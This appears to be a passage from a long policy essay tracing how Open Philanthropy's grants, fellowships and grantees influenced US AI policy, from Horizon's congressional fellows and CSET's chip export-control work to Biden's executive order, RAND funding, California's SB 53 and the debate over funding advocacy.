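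Senator Jim Banks's chip bill shows how hard it is to prove that a fellow influenced policy. Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Even if the fellow had drafted the whole bill, Banks could have asked for it first. Many Republicans with no ties to effective altruism wanted tighter controls on sales to China.

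### The law and custom of outside pay

Washington has long allowed private donors to pay people who help write federal law. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowship brings health professionals to Congress for a year, and Moore copied it when he founded TechCongress. Offices are keen to have these fellows. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress fellows received an average of seven offers each, according to figures Open Philanthropy collected.

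The Washington Examiner cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these placements, saying it lets non-profit organisations pay fellows in Congress and the administration. The act mainly lets federal agencies exchange staff with state governments, universities and other bodies, so it probably explains placements at the Defense Department better than those in a senator's office. The House and the Senate have their own ethics rules for people who work there but are paid by someone else.

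The arrangement is legal, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to the organisation funding them. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", he told the newspaper. Horizon is not an AI company, and fundsforNGOs, a directory of funders, reports that Horizon takes no corporate or government money. But Stretton's point about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on whether the funder seeks a profit, because a philanthropist who believes that AI could kill everyone also cares very much what Congress does about it.

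The same objection applies to a health foundation whose fellows work on health law. Horizon answers that the host directs the work. This is partly convincing, because a senator can reassign or dismiss a fellow and the funder can't overrule that. Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the Speaker's office, helping with a broadband bill. But aides also decide which experts to call and which risks to mention in a memo. A funder that places people who worry about one kind of danger makes their bosses more likely to hear about it, even if the funder gives no instructions.

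Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes an alternative, in which Congress employs its own experts. Congress did this from 1972 until the 1990s through the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports and was overseen by a board split equally between the two parties. The office cost $22 million in its last year, and Zach Graves, one of the people proposing a replacement, thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks private fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress relies on outsiders when it "can just hire it itself".

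Congress has partly done so, by building up a science and technology team of more than 100 people at its audit office. Until it does more, an office that turns away fellows because of their private funders will often be left with briefings from company lobbyists, whose employers have a much more direct financial interest. Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent $26 million, though only part of that concerned AI.

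### Who pays and who hosts in 2026

Horizon still recruits for all three original tracks. A notice at Rutgers University gives an August 30, 2026, deadline to apply for full-time jobs that start in 2027 and come with one to two years of funding. Other programmes now compete for the same people. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists. In July, fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts in federal offices for experienced specialists in AI and cybersecurity. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, runs a fellowship for conservatives already working in Congress or the administration, according to Transformer.

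It has become harder to see who pays for Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts while the public record names only the fund. The $10.9 million could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people who have never dealt with them, or from both. Horizon says its donors "span the ideological spectrum", but outsiders cannot check this from the filings. This is an avoidable weakness for an organisation that has already been accused of hidden influence.

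The offices and organizations that host Horizon's fellows are easier to identify. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had worked at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

That record may matter a good deal now, because the Trump administration has begun to attack effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior officials were targeting the movement by mid-September 2026. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a social media effort that cast its followers as the enemy. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to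 Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

A White House memo later that month called the effective altruism movement globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Yáñez-Richards also named Moskovitz and the former Open Philanthropy among the movement's main backers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, has called organisations tied to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" seeking tougher regulation.

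Raji feared that the network would protect the leading AI companies from competition, while the administration fears that it will hold those companies back and help China. Both could be partly right, since a licensing system might slow the leading companies and still keep smaller ones out.

Horizon risks losing its placements in executive agencies. Defense officials who took its fellows in earlier years now work under people who publicly denounce the movement that Horizon's first funder belonged to. Republican members of Congress make their own hiring decisions and may care more about having someone who understands chips than about that connection. But a fellow who hopes for a permanent job in this administration has a good reason to play down who paid for the first year. Doing so would make the original complaint about disclosure more justified than it was in 2023.

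## What happened when concrete policy proposals arrived?

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published a list of 12 policies that he tentatively thought the American government should adopt. Less than two years earlier, he had written that the field's veterans agreed on very few goals. Open Philanthropy continued to fund mostly research and people after the list appeared, and did not become a campaigning organisation. Meanwhile, some of the people it had already supported were working on rules inside the government, and critics complained that too few others were asking Congress to pass laws.

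### Muehlhauser's 12 ideas

Muehlhauser offered the list as his own opinion, not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares. Many of the ideas concerned "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. He suggested that a law could identify them by the computing power used to train them, with the threshold set at perhaps the amount $1 billion would buy in 2023.

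The last column of the table gives the nearest earlier version of each idea among people around Open Philanthropy. The matches are approximate.

| Idea in 2023 | Purpose | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Keep the riskiest models from spreading | CSET's 2020 work on export controls |
| Security features on advanced chips | Check compliance, limit use or shut chips down | 2020 report on verifiable claims |
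| Tracking of chips, licences for large clusters | Show the government who could train frontier models | Proposals that governments monitor AI |
| Licences to develop frontier models | Show the government who is training them | "Tighter regulation", which he could not judge in 2020 |
| Information security rules | Prevent theft of models | His 2021 list of company safeguards |
| Safety tests and independent audits | Find dangerous abilities and behaviour | Grants on high assurance |
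| Money for chosen kinds of safety research | Help safety methods catch up with AI | Flynn's 2017 recommendations |
| Money for defensive security research | Prevent theft of models | His 2021 list |
| A narrow antitrust exemption | Let companies cooperate on safety | Flynn's 2017 doubts about competition law |
| Incident reporting | Learn from accidents and near misses | 2020 report on verifiable claims |
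| Clearer liability for harm | Make carelessness expensive | Flynn's 2017 question about strict liability |
| Means of rapid shutdown | Stop a system in an emergency | His 2021 list |

So most of the ideas were thinkable in 2020, at least as research topics or good practice inside companies. In a footnote to his 2021 essay, Muehlhauser listed 17 possible layers of defence for high-stakes AI projects, from secure hardware and background checks to an equivalent of the locks on nuclear weapons. By 2023 he wanted the government to require some of these. Licensing departed most from the earlier ideas because it would let officials stop a company from building a model at all.

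He did not fully explain what had changed his mind. He wrote that "much has changed" and that recent advances had led many people to ask him for ideas. A day after publication, he added that the United States generally over-regulates. But half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and he thought this risk warranted ambitious regulation.

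Two of the ideas also drew on things that did not exist in 2020. For tracking chips, he suggested the threshold in the October 2022 American export controls. For testing, he pointed to the safety document that OpenAI had published with GPT-4 a month earlier.

Muehlhauser was now inclined to think that more time would help. Even so, he gave low priority to rules whose only benefit was to slow AI down, such as a law denying developers the "fair use" defence for copyrighted training data. He cared more about creating the ability to slow AI later, during the most dangerous period. This resembles the case for capacity-building, though the capacity here is legal powers rather than trained people. It has a similar weakness, since a government that can switch off data centres might do so for bad reasons or fail to when it should.

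He still worried that any of the ideas might do more harm than good, and he wrote that none had received enough scrutiny or been worked out in enough detail to put into effect. Earlier he had not known whether such policies would help, but he now guessed that they would.

Other people's proposals became more specific at about the same time. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House in 2023, recommended that the government require developers to report large training runs and require sellers of computing power to check who their biggest customers were. By July 2023 there were enough collections of proposals for an online index, *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*. The change therefore came between mid-2021 and mid-2023, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably sped it up.

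### Open Philanthropy's account in 2025

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that in the early years there "weren't many obvious interventions to make". They quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation to explain why Open Philanthropy had paid for academic research, new institutions and training. Their account agrees with the older documents, but it omits Karnofsky's leaning against regulation in 2016 and the worry in 2019 that CSET might prompt regulation too soon. Someone who read only the 2025 essay would think Open Philanthropy had started out closer to neutral on regulation than it did.

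Open Philanthropy divided its current AI work into three parts. The first is visibility, which includes testing what AI systems can do, forecasting and journalism. The second is safeguards, both technical and political. The third is capacity, which includes fellowships, career advice and support for graduate study. Building capacity, once the main response to uncertainty, became one of three stated aims.

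As examples of safeguards, Berger and Oehlsen named two bills they found valuable, the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and California's SB 53. Both would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had not named any bill it wanted passed. Berger and Oehlsen said they had funded "some but not all" of the policy work on their list, so the mention of SB 53 does not show that Open Philanthropy funded work on it.

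They also called disagreement among grantees "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Their example was two papers on whether language models could help people create biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training, while the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in risk. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. This is good evidence that its money did not go only to researchers who gave one answer to a technical question, but weaker evidence about politics, because researchers can disagree about present dangers and still want similar laws.

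### From CSET's reports to the chip export controls

The clearest path from an Open Philanthropy grant to a government policy involves computer chips. Flynn, who had reported the consensus against premature proposals in 2017, was at CSET by 2020, writing with Saif Khan about parts of the chip supply chain that the United States and its allies dominated. A government that controls such a "choke point" can stop a rival from buying something the rival cannot make itself.

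Khan recommended that several countries jointly restrict exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the list of his reports in CSET's *Saif Khan*. Matheny, then CSET's director, urged controls on the equipment in testimony to a House committee in September 2020. In 2021, Muehlhauser counted CSET's supply-chain work among the few projects that had made small advances.

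On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration adopted controls of this kind. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They also restricted chip-making equipment and supercomputers, as Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge, discussed later that month in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

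By then CSET's ideas had reached the government, along with some of its staff. In April 2021 Khan joined the National Security Council, where his work covered semiconductors, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by IFP, the think tank where he is now a fellow. Matheny was at the White House too. Estevez recalled in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that soon after he took office in spring 2022, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, the council's senior director for technology and national security, approached him over breakfast about chip controls.

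This is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a report and a rule. Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* also traces the choke-point theory to Flynn and Khan's 2020 articles, "as far as this author knows", though it rejects the theory. A critic has less reason to exaggerate CSET's importance than CSET has in its own annual reports. The National Security Commission on AI echoed the idea, but this is not independent support, because Matheny was a member.

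It is harder to say what would have happened without the grants. In April 2018, before CSET existed, the United States imposed controls on chip exports to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had illegally sold equipment containing American chips to Iran. Emily Weinstein of CSET said in 2022 that officials had begun to rethink export controls under President Obama and went further under President Trump. Matheny left for RAND in July 2022, three months before the rules appeared. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the policy through.

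Some new limits on selling chips to China would probably have come without the grants, which are more likely to have affected how broad the limits were and when they came. According to Estevez in *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Commerce might have won more of that argument if fewer people in the White House had studied chips for years. The rules also came out less than two months before ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about the computing power that AI needs.

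Whether the controls made the world safer is a separate question. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called holding China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. The Stimson Center article noted that companies kept designing chips to fall just inside the limits. Some had feared that the controls would make China more determined to build its own chips, but they may have had little effect on its determination. A senior American official quoted in CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* said that on a scale of one to ten, China had been "already an eleven" before the rules, though the official belonged to the government that imposed them and so was not neutral.

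Open Philanthropy's best-documented influence on policy was on these controls, which Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance, was not ready to recommend. He left them off his 2023 list because he saw both pros and cons. He thought they might be needed to make some of his other ideas work, since rules built into chips do less good if China has a separate supply chain.

### President Biden's executive order

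President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It covered many subjects, including discrimination, privacy and immigration. One part required companies to tell the government when they used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and to share their safety test results. Muehlhauser had wanted licences, but a duty to report would similarly show officials who was building powerful systems.

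GovAI had recommended such reporting that year, but this alone proves little, since many people had answered the White House's public request for suggestions. RAND, which Matheny by then led and Open Philanthropy partly funded, had a closer link. Politico reported in December 2023 that it had played a key role in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founders, had also worked on technology at the National Security Council, and CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) introduces him as the White House special adviser for AI, a later role.

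The administration would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without Open Philanthropy, because ChatGPT had made the subject urgent and most of the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But the reporting rule might have been missing or weaker. The rule did not last long, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The gifts to RAND

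Open Philanthropy's trust in Matheny outlasted his time at CSET. He took over RAND on July 5, 2022, according to citybiz's *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022). Nine months later Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, saying that his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. Four more gifts from the AI programme came on the same terms:

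| Date | Amount | How Matheny allocated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China research centre |

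These come to $27 million, almost 900 times the planning grant that RAND received in 2020. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion, for a total of at least $41 million.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the largest gift to the month President Biden signed the executive order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have supported some of the people involved, but its stated purposes were training and research, and the published record does not connect it to any clause of the order.

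Even after Muehlhauser had published his own ideas, Open Philanthropy still chose a person and let him choose the work. The gift in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* paid for the same kinds of training and research as the first one, although Open Philanthropy could have asked RAND to develop the licensing scheme or the rules on chip security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* shows that later uses included a new centre on China, so the money continued to support the study of great-power competition as well as AI safety.

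This arrangement lets an institution respond quickly when officials want help, as they evidently did in 2023. It also makes influence hard to trace. A grant for advocating a particular bill shows outsiders what the donor wants, but when one man decides how to spend the money, they have to infer it from what his staff do later.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It includes three of Muehlhauser's 2023 themes (visibility, testing and incident reporting) in some form, but does not require developers to get licences. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

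Open Philanthropy's clearest link is to the earlier bill. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had supported. Open Philanthropy later gave the center a $1,866,559 "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations before its support ended. General support for the center is not payment for its political arm's campaign, but it probably helped build the expertise and public profile the campaign relied on.

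Work on the companies' own safety policies may also have helped SB 53, though less directly. Several leading developers had adopted "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to apply a certain safeguard if its model shows a certain dangerous ability. Berger and Oehlsen listed the development of this structure among the work they valued, and named the evaluation group METR and the Carnegie Endowment alongside several companies and a British government department. SB 53 made it a legal requirement to publish such a plan. Legislatures can more easily require what companies already do, so the earlier work may have made the law more acceptable.

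Laws like SB 53 were also at risk from Congress, where Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the campaign against the moratorium relied on philanthropic support. 80,000 Hours has received money from Open Philanthropy and did not say in that passage who funded the campaign. The lopsided vote also suggests that many senators had other reasons to oppose the moratorium, such as pressure from their states' governments.

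Of the three policies, SB 53 has the weakest documented connection to Open Philanthropy's early grants. Wiener was determined enough to try again after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, and Newsom had convened his own experts on the subject in the meantime. The grants may have improved the ideas available to both men, but there is no good reason to think California needed the grants to pass an AI law.

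### Did Open Philanthropy neglect advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thought the field had far too few people doing the work that gets laws passed. The center tried to persuade Congress directly to adopt strong safety legislation. In 2025 he announced that the usual donors would not fund the center and that it would close unless it found money within 30 days. The center then closed. Green-Lowe wrote a series of essays arguing that Open Philanthropy and other funders had paid for too much research and too little advocacy.

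Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He based the figures on job titles and biographies on public websites. He left out the ten people at his own centre because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He did not publish the list of names, partly to protect privacy, so others cannot easily check how he classified people.

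He mainly argued that research only helps if enough people put it to use. If two people have a year to build houses, he wrote, it would be crazy for one of them to work full-time as a surveyor, but a thousand builders could make good use of one. He also listed 11 policies that researchers had proposed but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators.

The analogy is useful but imperfect, because many officials can use the same report, including people who have never met an AI safety advocate, whereas a surveyor's map serves one building site. CSET's work on chips affected policy without a mass campaign because its authors knew the subject and then went to work for the government. That route works best for decisions that a president or an agency can make alone. Passing a law requires persuading legislators, so Green-Lowe's criticism is strongest where it concerns Congress. Laws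 are also harder to undo than executive orders like President Biden's, which was revoked.

Green-Lowe believed that Open Philanthropy's uncertainty was no longer a good excuse. He argued that any of a wide range of rules would be better than none, whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2047. His centre estimated that its own proposal would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion.

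This is a persuasive case for some regulation, but a donor can't use it to choose which bill to back. Muehlhauser had changed his mind about subsidies for chips and research within a year, and a campaign for the wrong rule can make a better one harder to pass. Still, requiring an outside check before a company releases an extremely powerful model seems much less likely to backfire than a subsidy that speeds up the whole industry. Open Philanthropy did not have to settle every big question before supporting a requirement like that.

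Green-Lowe also blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. At five major AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, he counted the equivalent of five staff with political experience and 19 with research backgrounds. He suspected they preferred work like their own. He had a stake in this explanation, since the same funders had turned him down. According to a separate account, his centre closed because of both the funders' demanding standards and its own mistakes, such as bad hires.

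Muehlhauser had already answered similar complaints in late 2024. He said Open Philanthropy lacked the money, staff and knowledge to do everything, and often declined projects because another funder would suit them better. His team spent almost no time advocating specific policies, but funded many people and organisations to develop and promote their own ideas, and some grantees wanted opposite things. He thought AI companies needed "substantial regulatory guardrails", and said grantees regularly promoted policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

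He did not dispute that advocacy was the smaller part of the portfolio. He wrote that most of the money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, because the dangers and the right responses were still so uncertain. This is close to the reasoning of 2020, though he now had policies he tentatively favoured. He was more confident that government should act than about any particular action, so a mixed group of grantees still made sense to him.

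Donor preferences also constrained Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Good Ventures had told the organisation that it did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said other donors were willing to fund such work and that his team had searched for years but found few promising projects. One critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would discourage people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser said the share was lower, particularly for AI governance.

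Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy, so the claim that it refused to is too strong. It recommended $580,236 for Good Ancestors, an Australian group, to advocate for policies against catastrophic risks, though this was much less than it gave RAND. Green-Lowe was probably right that the balance of funding shifted slowly toward advocacy once people had specific laws to propose, but the closure of one organisation is poor evidence of how much more its supporters could have achieved.

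### Opposition from industry and the White House

By 2025 people who wanted AI laws faced much richer opponents. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI's growing economic importance had produced "a new and well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts". That August, Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Open Philanthropy had given CSET a similar sum over several years, but CSET is a think tank and could not spend the money on election campaigns.

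Nvidia fought the chip controls differently. The 2022 rules had surprised the company, and its lobbyists struggled in Washington, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then began dealing directly with President Trump. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% payments to the government (CNAS, *Export Controls*, 2025). Huang also hoped to sell a downgraded version of a more powerful chip, and Trump said he thought Huang was coming to see him again about it.

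Years of expert work had helped create the controls, but the head of one company was able to loosen them by talking to the president. Trained officials can explain what a chip will let China do, but they can't stop a president who has decided to allow its sale. This limits what capacity can achieve. Well-funded advocates would have faced the same limit, though they might have made the decision politically harder.

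Critics attacked Open Philanthropy's network for opposite reasons. In 2023 a left-wing critic blamed longtermists such as Matheny and Khan for helping to start a new cold war with China. In its attacks of September 2026, the Trump administration treated the network's caution as a help to China. Both exaggerated how much the network's members agreed, but the chip controls gave the left-wing critic's charge some basis.

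In December 2025 President Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. By October 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, so the duties Muehlhauser wanted the federal government to impose existed mainly in state laws like California's or in companies' promises.

Export controls had kept more support in Washington. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made the case for them to the Senate banking committee. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) called them important to preserving America's technological, economic and national-security advantages. Those are good reasons for a senator worried about China, but they differ from Danzig's reasons for wanting the security establishment to be more careful. A chip policy based on Feith's reasons could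 survive without making anyone more cautious about accidents.

Some of the people behind the 2022 rules still argue for them. Khan does so from outside government. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic and says strong controls are essential. He may be as sincere as he was at the White House, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and officials have reason to keep that in mind when he asks them to restrict those developers' access to chips.
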